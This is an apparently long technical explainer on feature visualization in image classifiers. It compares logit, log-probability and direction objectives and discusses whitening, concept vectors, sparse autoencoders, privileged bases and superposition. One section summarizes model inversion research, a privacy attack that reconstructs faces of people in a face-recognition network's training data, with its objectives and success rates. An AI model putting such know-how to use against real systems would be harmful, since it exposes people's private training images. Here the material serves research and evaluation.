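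$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid k) \propto p(\mathbf{x})\, p(k \mid \mathbf{x}) .$$

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each step of the search becomes

$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = \mathbf{x}_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(\mathbf{x}_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log p(k \mid \mathbf{x}_t) + \text{noise} .$$

The first gradient makes the image more realistic, the second makes the classifier more confident in class $k$, and the noise adds variety. The class term in this derivation is the log probability. If we put the logit in its place, the target distribution becomes

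$$p(\mathbf{x})\, e^{s_k} = p(\mathbf{x})\, p(k \mid \mathbf{x}) \sum_j e^{s_j},$$

which favors images with a lot of evidence for any class. Such images can be informative about the network, but they are not a fair sample of the class.

The argument relies on a good $p(\mathbf{x})$. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues estimated its gradient with a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from its input. The output minus the input points roughly toward more probable inputs. In their better versions, the search changed the input code of an image generator instead of the pixels. With the log probability as the class term, they produced 227 × 227 pixel images, many of them nearly photorealistic, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

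They suspected that earlier attempts with the plain probability had failed because of the factor $p_k$ in its gradient, not because the objective included the other logits. They recommended the log probability for future activation maximization. Their success shows that it can work well, but they didn't compare it with the logit under the same conditions. Olah and colleagues partly agreed, writing that with very strong regularization from a generative model, probabilities can be "a very principled thing to optimize".

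The argument is much less convincing with a weak prior, because even noise can get a class probability close to 1. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* interprets optimization without a prior as assuming that all images are equally likely. A squared penalty on pixel values corresponds to a Gaussian prior centered on a blank image, which is only slightly more informative.

*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) uses this combination, $\log p_k - \lambda \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert^2$, to define a typical image of a class. The images are mostly gray, with a few edges and patches of color in strategic places, and often look unnatural despite a strong class response. The paper attributes the gray to the penalty. Saturation probably adds to it, because once $p_k$ is close to 1, adding detail increases the penalty more than it increases $\log p_k$.

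### Logit differences

The difference between two logits is a middle course. It equals the log odds of one class against the other:

$$s_k - s_j = \log \frac{p_k}{p_j} .$$

When the objective is the difference between two class logits, any constant added to both cancels, as it does in a probability. Unlike a probability, the difference doesn't saturate, because the weights on the two gradients stay at 1 and −1. The 2019 survey suggests using this objective to study how a network tells similar classes apart, for example by raising the "impala" logit while lowering the "hartebeest" logit.

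A difference covers only the rival that the researcher picked, and a third class may end up with a higher score than either. One can instead subtract the highest rival logit at each step,

$$J = s_k - \max_{j \neq k} s_j ,$$

although the rival may then change during the optimization. *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models* (2024) goes further and compares the target with several of the strongest rivals.

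Both versions still have the original problem with probability. Half of the weight always falls on the rival class, so the optimizer can still raise the score by removing evidence for that class, and it keeps doing so long after the target's logit has become the higher one. A difference image is best read next to the two separate logit images. If a horn shape appears in both the difference image and the impala image, it is probably evidence for "impala", while a pattern that appears only in the difference image may be there to suppress "hartebeest".

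### Recent practice and measured comparisons

Researchers who visualize classes still mostly use logits. Fel and colleagues used them in 2023 for a ResNet50 and two vision transformers, and the scores they introduced for comparing visualization methods apply only to logit images. Zhu and Cangelosi optimized logits in 2025 for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. Prototype Generation, Tagade and Rumbelow's entry in a contest to identify hidden triggers planted in a network, also maximizes the class logit, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024). The *Feature Visualization* page in the documentation for the Xplique library recommends removing the softmax before visualization.

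Most measured comparisons come from research on model inversion, a privacy attack that tries to reconstruct the faces of people in a face-recognition network's training data. Each person is a class, so the attack is a form of class visualization, usually with an image generator trained on public photographs of other people. Researchers count a reconstruction as successful if a separate classifier recognizes the right person in it.

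The traditional objective in this field is the cross-entropy loss, and minimizing it for one class is the same as maximizing $\log p_k$. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still gives it as its example of a standard loss. Several papers have replaced it, but their explanations of what was wrong with it conflict.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network*, attributed the weakness of cross-entropy to saturation. They instead maximized the target logit minus the highest rival logit, and compared the two objectives on the first 100 people in a dataset of celebrity faces. With cross-entropy, the gradient soon fell to nearly zero and the target logit leveled off. With the difference, the target logit kept rising and the attack succeeded more often, especially when the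 public photographs were less like the private ones. Late in the optimization, the difference puts far more weight on the strongest rival than the log probability does, so it should have done worse if weight on rivals were what spoils probability images. Saturation therefore seems to have been the larger problem, at least with a generator as the prior.

Ngoc-Bao Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023), in *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, gave the older explanation instead: cross-entropy can improve by lowering rivals, which doesn't bring the image any closer to the training photographs. They maximized the logit alone. If $h$ is the activation vector just before the final layer and $w_k$ holds the weights for class $k$, the logit is $h \cdot w_k$ (counting the bias as an extra weight). A crude way to increase it is to make $h$ longer, so they added a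 penalty:

$$J = h \cdot w_k - \lambda \lVert h - h_{\text{reg}} \rVert^2 ,$$

where $h_{\text{reg}}$ is a reference vector estimated from public images. They plotted the results for three people chosen at random. Cross-entropy failed to get close to the private photographs for two of them, while the new objective came close for all three.

They also found that a high probability can be misleading even with a generator. Of 1,500 faces made with cross-entropy, 26.7% had a low loss in the network under attack but a high loss in another network. To counter this, they optimized each face for several networks at once, including copies trained to imitate the one under attack. Together with the new objective, this raised the success rate by 11.8% on a standard test, to over 90%. The increase doesn't isolate the effect of the logit, because it combines both changes and the new objective also includes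 a penalty on $h$.

The ranking of objectives can also depend on the rest of the method. *MIBench* (2024) compared several objectives on a ResNet-152 face classifier. The Poincaré loss, which measures a distance in curved space between the rescaled logits and the ideal answer, did best without the extra networks. A loss labeled "logit" did best with them, and adding them raised its success rate from 88.6% to 94.5%. This loss may not be the logit objective, because MIBench implements it with PyTorch's NLLLoss function, which gives the logit objective if its input is raw logits but ordinary cross-entropy if its input is log probabilities.

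Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, come closest to a direct comparison. They used an ordinary ResNet classifier to steer a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. Their objective was

$$J = s_k - \log \sum_j e^{\tau s_j} .$$

At $\tau = 1$ this is the log probability. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the second term becomes a constant and only the logit remains. For the logits (2, 1, 0) and $\tau = 0.5$, the weights on the three gradients are 0.747, −0.154 and −0.093. These weights sum to 0.5 instead of 0, so half of any evidence shared by all classes stays in the objective.

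Ma and colleagues measured image quality with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. The distance fell from 6.20 at $\tau = 1$ to 5.62 at 0.8, 5.45 at 0.7 and 5.27 at 0.5, then rose slightly to 5.30 at 0.3. Moving partway from the log probability toward the logit therefore improved the score, but the series doesn't include the pure logit. The distance also measures how realistic the images are, not how well they show what the classifier responds to.

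In one example, the gradient of the log probability faded over the last 50 of 250 steps, while at $\tau = 0.5$ it traced the outline of a dog more and more clearly. Ma and colleagues also offered a geometric explanation. If two classes are spread along a line in equal bell curves centered at 0 and 4, typical members of the second class are near 4, but its probability keeps rising beyond that point because moving right always makes the first class less likely. Maximizing the log probability therefore pushes the image past 4 into a region with hardly any examples. If the second logit were the height of its own bell curve on a log scale, maximizing it would stop at 4. But the usual training doesn't guarantee such a logit. A classifier with logits 0 and $4x - 8$ gives the same probabilities, and its second logit also rises without limit.

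## How is an arbitrary direction visualized?

A class logit is the dot product of an activation vector with a list of weights, plus a constant. Researchers can use the same kind of objective in any layer and with any weights. If $h$ is the activation vector at one position and $v$ is the target direction, the plain direction objective is

$$J = h \cdot v = \sum_z v_z h_z .$$

If $v$ has a 1 for one channel and zeros for the rest, this objective is the spatial neuron objective, and its average over all positions is the channel objective. Lucent offers both the single-position and averaged versions for arbitrary weights, as `neuron_weight` and `channel_weight`. The gradient is the sum of the channels' gradients with the same weights, and combining 500 channels takes hardly more computation than using one.

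Researchers usually make such images because networks rarely use a channel in isolation. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) compares channels to letters. The alphabet is a basis for English, but the ways letters combine into words reveal much more about what English can express.

### Length and angle

The dot product ignores activity at right angles to the target. Suppose a layer has two channels and the target is $v = (1, 0)$. The activation vector $h = (3, 4)$ has a dot product of 3 with the target, while $h = (2, 0)$ has a dot product of 2. The first vector scores higher even though most of its activity is in the other channel and the second points exactly along the target. Multiplying the dot product by the cosine similarity, $\cos\theta = h \cdot v / (\lVert h \rVert \lVert v \rVert)$, changes the scores to 1.8 and 2, so the second vector now scores higher.

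| Quantity | $h = (3, 4)$ | $h = (2, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length of $h$ | 5 | 2 |
| Dot product | 3 | 2 |
| Cosine | 0.6 | 1 |
| Dot product × cosine | 1.8 | 2 |
| Dot product × cosine² | 1.08 | 2 |
| Dot product × cosine⁴ | 0.39 | 2 |

*Activation Atlases* gives the general form

$$J_n = \frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h \rVert \lVert v \rVert)^n} = (h \cdot v)\cos^n\theta = \lVert h \rVert \lVert v \rVert \cos^{n+1}\theta .$$

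Doubling the length of $h$ doubles the score for any $n$. The power $n$ determines how much longer an activation vector must be to make up for a poor angle. A vector at 60 degrees to the target has a cosine of 0.5, so to match the score of an aligned vector it must be twice as long at $n = 0$, four times as long at $n = 1$ and 32 times as long at $n = 4$.

The gradient shows how this changes the search. If $v$ has length 1,

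$$\frac{\partial J_n}{\partial h} = \cos^n\theta \left[ (n+1)\,v - n\cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} \right].$$

At $h = (3, 4)$, the gradient is (1, 0) for $n = 0$, so it does not push the second channel up or down. For $n = 1$ it is about (0.98, −0.29), which also pushes the second channel down. However, the factor $\cos^n\theta$ makes the gradient weak when $n$ is high and the cosine is small. If the cosine on the starting noise is only 0.1, the gradient at $n = 4$ is about 2,000 times weaker than that of the plain dot product.

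An objective that uses only the cosine ignores the length of the activation vector. The vectors (0.001, 0) and (2, 0) both have a cosine of 1 with the direction (1, 0), so an image could get a perfect score even if the layer's activations are almost zero. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, maximized the cosine alone. They report that doing this naively often produces high-frequency artifacts like those in adversarial examples, and they added random transformations to suppress them. Other objectives also produce noise without a regularizer, so the cosine may not be the cause.

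Another problem with odd powers is that opposite vectors get the same score. At $n = 1$ the numerator is a square, so $h = (-2, 0)$ scores 2, the same as $(2, 0)$, whereas at $n = 2$ it scores −2. If the starting noise has a negative dot product with the target, gradient ascent with an odd power moves toward the opposite direction. Reinbold and Westermann (2020), in *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe the points where $h \cdot v = 0$ as minima when the power is odd and saddle points when it is even. The problem can't occur if the layer is read after ReLU and $v$ has no negative weights, because the dot product is then never negative. In other cases, replacing any cosine below a small positive floor with that floor solves the problem, because a negative dot product then gives a negative score.

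If the objective includes a cosine, it also matters whether one averages over positions before or after computing it. Suppose the activation vectors at two positions are (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the target is (1, 1). Each vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the target, but their average, (2, 2), has a cosine of 1. An objective that averages first can therefore favor an image in which the parts of the combination appear only at separate positions.

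### Settings in the reference code

The notebook *Simple Activation Atlas* reproduces the method in Lucid for mixed4c. It reads the activation vector at the center of the grid, uses a power of 4 and sets a floor of 0.1 on the cosine:

$$J = (h \cdot v)\,\max(0.1, \cos\theta)^4 .$$

Below the floor, the second factor is a constant 0.0001, so the objective is a scaled-down dot product whose gradient points straight toward the target. The notebook's optimizer, Adam, largely compensates for the small scale.

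The code computes something slightly different from this intended formula. It takes the mean over channels instead of the sum and divides only by the length of $h$, not by the length of $v$. For a layer with $C$ channels, the quantity it compares with the floor of 0.1 is $\lVert v \rVert \cos\theta / C$. In mixed4c, which has 512 channels, this can exceed the floor only if $v$ is longer than 51.2. With a target of length 1, the cosine term therefore has no effect, and the objective is the plain dot product at every step.

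Xplique, another software package, uses a lower default power of 2. Its *Feature Visualization* page advises a higher value to give the angle more weight in the objective.

### Whitening

The notebook also whitens the target. In ordinary data some channels vary much more than others and many rise and fall together, so the cloud of activation vectors is stretched. Let $M$ be the second-moment matrix, the average of $h h^\top$ over many ordinary activation vectors. Multiplying every vector by $M^{-1/2}$ removes the stretching, and the dot product in the new coordinates is

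$$(M^{-1/2}h) \cdot (M^{-1/2}v) = h \cdot (M^{-1}v) .$$

One can therefore keep the original activations and just replace $v$ with $M^{-1}v$, as the notebook does.

For example, suppose that a certain texture raises only the first of two channels, while high contrast raises both equally. Each activation vector is then

$$h = \alpha\,(1, 0) + \beta\,(1, 1),$$

where $\alpha$ is the amount of texture and $\beta$ the amount of contrast. If the two are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 1 and 4,

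$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1.25 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

High contrast without texture might give $h = (4, 4)$. The original target (1, 0) scores this 4 and pure texture, at (2, 0), only 2. The whitened target (1, −1) scores the contrast 0 and the texture 2. It subtracts the second channel because that channel indicates how much of the first channel's activity comes from contrast.

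*Activation Atlases* reports that whitening can improve the images, but says "We don't yet fully understand this phenomenon." The example suggests one explanation, which is that whitening turns the direction along which a network writes a concept into the direction that reads it back. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) restates a 2014 result that if a concept moves activations along $v$, the best linear detector of the concept is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary for other reasons. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) makes the same distinction for vision networks, and calls the writing direction the encoding direction and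 the reading direction the decoding direction. In the example, these are (1, 0) and (1, −1).

The notebook doesn't subtract the mean before computing $M$, so $M$ is the covariance matrix plus the outer product of the mean with itself. After ReLU the mean is well above zero, so the whitened target also discounts the pattern of activity that nearly every image produces.

Another possible explanation is that whitening makes the search easier. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) found that whitening evens out the optimization landscape when training sparse autoencoders. This explanation fits less well here because the notebook changes only the target, not the image or the coordinates in which the optimizer moves. Neither paper tested the idea on optimized images.

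Whitening can also produce a target that looks quite unlike the original. In the example, the target (2, 1) becomes (1, −0.75), with a negative weight on a channel that was active. The weight is negative because when the first channel is at 2, the second would typically be about 1.6, and the target has only 1. The notebook then takes the cosine between the whitened target and the unwhitened activations, which is 0.8 for the vector (2, 0) but only 0.45 for the original target (2, 1). A cosine computed wholly in whitened coordinates would be highest for (2, 1) itself. The notebook's images may therefore emphasize what distinguishes an activation vector from ordinary ones and reproduce the vector itself less faithfully.

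### Random directions

The simplest way to get a direction is to draw one at random, which is useful for testing the method. Reinbold and Westermann drew 150 random targets in mixed4c with no negative weights and added 150 single channels. They optimized an image for each with a cosine power of 2, using one summary value per channel (a local maximum followed by an average over positions).

The activations of the finished images were typically about 45 degrees from the target direction, though the angle varied widely. At 45 degrees the cosine is about 0.7, so about half of the squared length of the activation vector lay outside the target direction. Even with the cosine squared in the objective, then, an image optimized for one direction usually also produces substantial activation in others. Measuring this angle after optimization takes little computation, and it seems sensible to report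 it alongside the image.

The next experiment was to estimate the target $v$ from the optimized image. The gradient is zero at an optimum and, apart from a scalar factor, depends linearly on $v$, so one can solve for the $v$ that makes it as small as possible. The estimates were usually within about 10 degrees of the true target, much closer than the activations were. Without the cosine term, the estimates got worse with more than about 96 of the layer's 512 channels. Beyond 256 channels, most were at right angles to the true target.

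This suggests that the cosine term ties an image more closely to one direction, while under the plain dot product the same image could be near-optimal for many directions. However, the result comes from a single recovery method, which succeeds with the cosine term partly because that term changes the equations.

Whether people find random directions as easy to interpret as single channels is a separate question.

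### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can also start from a concept that they already have in mind. They collect images that show it, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random images. They then run both sets through the network and train a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart. The probe draws a flat boundary,

$$h \cdot v + b = 0,$$

and the vector $v$ at right angles to the boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV, as *FastCAV* (2025) defines it. Here $h$ may also include every position in the layer, so that the probe can weight the same channel differently in different parts of the image.

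An image optimized for a CAV shows what the probe responds to, which may not be the concept the researcher intended. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this with 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in a late layer of ResNet50. They trained each probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. The layer has so many dimensions that every probe could separate its training examples perfectly, but the average accuracy on new photographs was 81%.

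To see how much of that came from the surroundings, they collected each probe's false positives, such as photographs without a horse that the "horse" probe had labeled as horses. They then trained a second probe with 50 of these as its positive examples. Although the second probes were trained without images of the object, they detected it with 74% accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50%. The mean cosine between the first and second probes' vectors was 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which share a setting, had a cosine of 0.44.

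The optimized images agreed with these numbers. The image for the "car" CAV seemed to contain road and vegetation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then removed the component that the CAV shared with its false-positive counterpart,

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (v \cdot v_{\text{fp}})\,v_{\text{fp}},$$

where both vectors have length 1, and the road and vegetation became much less prominent. At a cosine of 0.62, this step removes about 38% of the vector's squared length.

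They also trained probes to match the object's outline, so that the contributions $v \cdot h$ at each position were high inside the outline and low outside it. The resulting images had less water around boats, fewer roads around cars and less grass or hay around horses. For cars, ordinary probes tended to pick out wheels, while outline-trained probes tended to pick out shiny metal.

These are judgments by eye, but they show that direction images are useful for detecting probes that have learned the background. Many probes for "building" also relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps as a sign of sky. Maps of where the probe responded showed this, but it was hard to see in other visualizations, including the direction images.

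A simpler way to get a concept direction is to subtract the average activation vector of images without the concept from that of images with it. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) calls the result a pattern-CAV and finds it more robust to noise than a classifier's vector. In theory the two vectors can differ a lot, as (1, 0) and (1, −1) do in the contrast example, because the classifier may give weight to channels that only help it cancel interference. The difference may be small in practice, though. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern-CAVs and classifier CAVs typically gave indistinguishable visualizations, and were surprised by the high cosine similarity between the vectors.

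### Dictionary elements

Probes need labeled examples. Dictionary methods instead look for directions that recur in a large collection of activation vectors, and someone then has to work out what each one means. Non-negative matrix factorization approximates every activation vector as a sum of dictionary elements,

$$h \approx \sum_i u_i d_i,$$

with no negative numbers in either the amounts $u_i$ or the elements $d_i$. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applies feature visualization to elements found by CRAFT, a method of this type, in classes such as chain saw, English springer and golf ball. It shows each optimized image next to the pieces of photographs that activate the element most, which gives the reader a check on both. Görgün and colleagues also visualize CRAFT elements, but they use the cosine similarity to find the position in each reference photograph that best matches the element,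 and then let that position guide the image.

An activation vector can have a large dot product with a dictionary element that contributes little or nothing to the vector's factorization. For example, if the dictionary consists of (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activation vector (3, 3) has a dot product of 3 with (1, 0), but its factorization is three times (1, 1) and none of (1, 0). The amount of one element depends on how much of the vector the other elements can represent, so the plain dot-product objective and the factorization can give different results for whether an image contains the feature.

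Sparse autoencoders compute the amounts directly, with a separate vector for each feature. In a basic version,

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + b_i), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i d_i + c .$$

Training keeps most of the feature activations $z_i$ at or near zero. The encoder vector $e_i$ determines when feature $i$ is active, and the decoder vector $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$, so either vector can be the target of visualization. Maximizing the encoder's output shows what activates the feature. This is the plain dot-product objective with $v = e_i$, and the output is best measured before the ReLU. Maximizing alignment with the decoder vector, using the dot-times-cosine objective with $v = d_i$, shows what the layer's activity looks like when the feature accounts for nearly all of it.

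In the contrast example, a good autoencoder would have the decoder vector (1, 0) for texture and the encoder vector (1, −1). These are 45 degrees apart even though the encoder recovers the amount of texture exactly. If the layer is read before ReLU, channels can be negative, so $h = (0, -3)$ scores 3 on the encoder vector and 0 on the decoder vector. An image optimized for the encoder vector can therefore get part of its score by suppressing channels that usually accompany interference.

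An autoencoder feature has an encoder vector and a decoder vector, and it isn't obvious which one to treat as the feature's direction. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) observe that researchers use the encoder to detect a concept and the decoder to steer a model. They measured the dot product $e_i \cdot d_i$ for autoencoders trained on two language models. Many features had values near 1, as in the contrast example, but a substantial fraction had values near 0, where the two vectors are almost at right angles. The features near 0 tended to be harder to interpret and less likely to reappear in a second training run, and Brzozowski and Chung suspect that they are artifacts of training. If vision autoencoders behave the same way, the encoder and decoder images for a feature near 0 could have little in common, so it would be worth checking the dot product before optimizing an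 image.

Flovik (2025) uses both vectors in *SALVE*. The network is a ResNet-18 fine-tuned to recognize ten kinds of object, and the autoencoder takes as input the 512 channel averages just before the final layer. To make the images, Flovik maximizes the encoder's output, with the usual kinds of penalty and random transformation. The image for a "golf ball" feature began as noise, then developed circular shapes and finally the dimpled texture of golf balls. Because the encoder's output depends on averages over positions, maximizing it favors repeated patterns, just as the channel objective does. The feature was the dominant one for its class, so the image is a fairly easy test, and maximizing the class logit might have produced a similar image.

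To change the network's behavior, Flovik uses the feature's decoder vector instead, scaling each weight in the final layer up or down according to the size of the matching entry in that vector. Suppressing the "church" feature this way reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes. This is strong evidence that the decoder vector matters to the network's behavior, but it doesn't directly validate the picture, which came from the encoder vector.

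SALVE's autoencoder has no ReLU, so its features can be negative as well as positive. Flovik identifies a class's dominant feature by the absolute value of its average, so a feature could be dominant because it is strongly negative for that class. In that case, maximizing the feature would show the opposite of what the photographs have in common, and the researcher would have to minimize it instead.

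## Are single neurons better targets than other directions?

A layer with 512 channels has 512 units but infinitely many directions, and gradient ascent can produce an image for any of them. Most researchers have chosen units as their targets. There is good evidence that many networks treat their units differently from other directions, but people find some learned directions easier to interpret than units.

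### Privileged bases

Suppose one layer multiplies its input by the weights $W_1$ and the next multiplies the result by $W_2$, with nothing in between. For any rotation $Q$ of the activation space,

$$W_2 W_1 \mathbf{x} = (W_2 Q^{-1})(Q W_1)\,\mathbf{x} .$$

The network on the right computes the same function, but its channels are mixtures of the original ones. Every rotation gives another such network, so we have no reason to expect a channel to mean more than a random direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. A layer has a privileged basis if something in the architecture, such as a ReLU on each channel, makes its axes different from other directions.

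Applying ReLU before a rotation can give a different result from applying it after. For example, rotating $h = (1, -1)$ by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (1, 0), which the same rotation turns into (0.71, 0.71).

New weights in the next layer can't correct the difference. ReLU turns both (1, −1) and (1, −3) into (1, 0), so the original next layer receives the same input in both cases. If the rotation comes first, it receives (1.41, 0) and (2.83, 0). Any weights that turn (1.41, 0) back into (1, 0) also turn (2.83, 0) into (2, 0) instead of (1, 0).

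According to *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), the only invertible linear maps that give the same result whether applied before or after ReLU are those that reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. For GELU, the smoother function that many vision transformers use in their feed-forward layers, only reordering works, according to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026). The keys and queries in attention have no such function. The network compares a key with a query by their dot product, which stays the same if both rotate together. This may partly explain why single dimensions of keys and queries gave uninterpretable images, while the feed-forward layers gave readable ones.

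A ReLU makes an axis special only if it changes some of the channel's values. If a channel is positive for every image in the data, its ReLU has no effect. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) makes this precise in terms of whether a task "uses" each axis, and argues that hard tasks use many or all of them.

An axis can be special without being interpretable. ReLU encourages features to line up with units, because a feature with its own unit can have its own threshold. But ReLU works just as well on a unit that responds to both cats and cars as on one that responds only to cats. Elhage and colleagues describe a privileged basis as a minimal condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable, and show that features often don't line up with the axes.

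### Comparing units with random directions

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues challenged the practice of interpreting single units early on, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They used a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. For each network, they searched held-out images for those with the largest dot product $h \cdot v$, where $v$ was either the axis of one unit or a random direction. In both networks, the top images for a random direction had as much in common as the top images for a unit. For example, the top images for one unit showed digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction showed digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the whole space, not in the individual units. However, they judged a few rows of images by eye and reported no counts,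 so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a count. They combined several labeled datasets into one, called Broden, that covers 1,197 visual concepts, including colors, textures, objects and object parts. Most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these regions with the labeled ones:

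$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both regions}}{\text{area in at least one region}} .$$

They called a unit a detector for a concept if this ratio, the intersection over union, was above 0.04 across the whole dataset. This threshold is low. If the unit marks 100 pixels and the label covers 200, an overlap of 12 pixels is enough, because 12/288 is about 0.042.

Bau and colleagues applied the test to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They then rotated the layer's activation space at random and counted again. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If interpretable directions were everywhere, the rotation would have changed which concepts the axes detect but not how many. When they rotated the space gradually, the count kept falling as the rotation grew.

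*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of this work, repeats the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The count fell in both. The researchers also retrained the layers that followed, and accuracy reached 51.7% with rotated activations and 51.9% with the original ones. The rotation therefore made the axes much less interpretable with almost no loss of accuracy.

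This is consistent with the claim that ReLU breaks the symmetry, because the researchers rotated the activations after ReLU, where the next weights can undo the rotation. *On the Symmetries* instead rotated a small network's activations before ReLU and retrained the later layers. This reduced accuracy significantly more than reordering and rescaling the channels did. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) also concludes that the basis matters, but it finds that a network can reach the same accuracy with more than one basis.

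If ReLU makes the units more interpretable than other directions, removing it should remove the advantage. *On the Symmetries* repeated the rotation test on three ImageNet networks. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation, as it had in AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, the number stayed the same. In ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no ReLU there, the number rose. This is strong evidence that the advantage comes from the activation function, though both networks without that ReLU had far fewer interpretable units before rotation.

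The third comparison, in *Feature Visualization*, is the least formal. Olah and colleagues looked at both dataset examples and optimized images and found that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units. They gave no rates, and they chose the random directions in their figure for being interpretable.

### Why the early results can both be right

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether the few images that activate a direction most strongly look alike, while Bau and colleagues tested whether all of its strong responses match a single labeled concept. A mixed direction can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

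Suppose a direction gives a dog unit a weight of 0.8 and a car unit a weight of 0.6, and both units reach a maximum of 10. The best dog photographs score 8 and the best car photographs score 6, so the top images are all dogs and the direction looks like a dog detector. But if a strong response is anything above 5, it includes dog photographs that activate the dog unit above 6.25 and car photographs that activate the car unit above 8.33, so the direction's overlap with the label "dog" is much lower than among the top images.

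In the longer Network Dissection paper, the top images for a combination of units looked very consistent for some concepts, such as heads, but the combination matched the concept less well across the whole dataset than a single unit did.

The count is also biased, because it covers only concepts that Broden labels. A direction that responds consistently to something unlabeled isn't counted. The 80% drop is therefore good evidence that units match human-labeled concepts better than random directions do, but it doesn't rule out better directions that a random rotation would almost never find.

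The example suggests that an optimized image may make a random direction appear more meaningful than it is. Gradient ascent searches for the strongest response, so the image may show only the dog.

### Superposition

A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. For example, when Olah and colleagues generated varied images for unit 55 of mixed4e, they got cats, foxes and cars. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions.

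An $n$-dimensional space can have at most $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with $n$. Features that lie along nearly perpendicular directions interfere with each other, because each active feature also looks like a slight activation of others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

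Elhage and colleagues trained a small model to store five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the model kept only the two most important ones, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, stresses that storing more features than dimensions requires both sparsity and a nonlinearity. If either is missing, the model keeps the most important directions and drops the rest.

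The pentagon shows how superposition can cause an optimized image to mix features. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. If the first feature lies along the first unit's axis, that unit responds with 1 to the first feature, 0.31 to each of its two neighbors, and negatively to the other two. An image with only the first feature scores 1, but adding both neighbors raises the score to 1.62.

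Choosing the correct feature direction doesn't solve this problem. Here the unit's axis is already the first feature's direction, and the three features sum to a vector of length 1.62 along it. The cosine is therefore 1, so the mixture also scores higher under the dot-times-cosine objective. The overlap does little harm on ordinary images because the three features rarely occur together in them, but the optimizer can combine them.

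Units can be polysemantic without superposition, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. Suppose a layer has two units and only two features, which point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The first unit responds to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own axis. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes this rotation from superposition and from composition, in which a layer represents an object by activating several features together.

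A layer could represent four colors and four shapes with 16 units, one for each colored shape. A compositional code needs only eight, four for color and four for shape, and adding superposition can reduce the number further. In one of Olah's examples, units A and B together represent "green", while D and E together represent "square". An image optimized for unit A alone might mix green with another color that also uses A, while an image optimized for the direction A + B should favor green.

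### Learned directions

Superposition suggests looking for directions that recur in the data instead of choosing them at random. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*. They used an automatic interpretability index, which is the average similarity between all pairs of the five images that most activate a direction. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares two images by their activations in another network.

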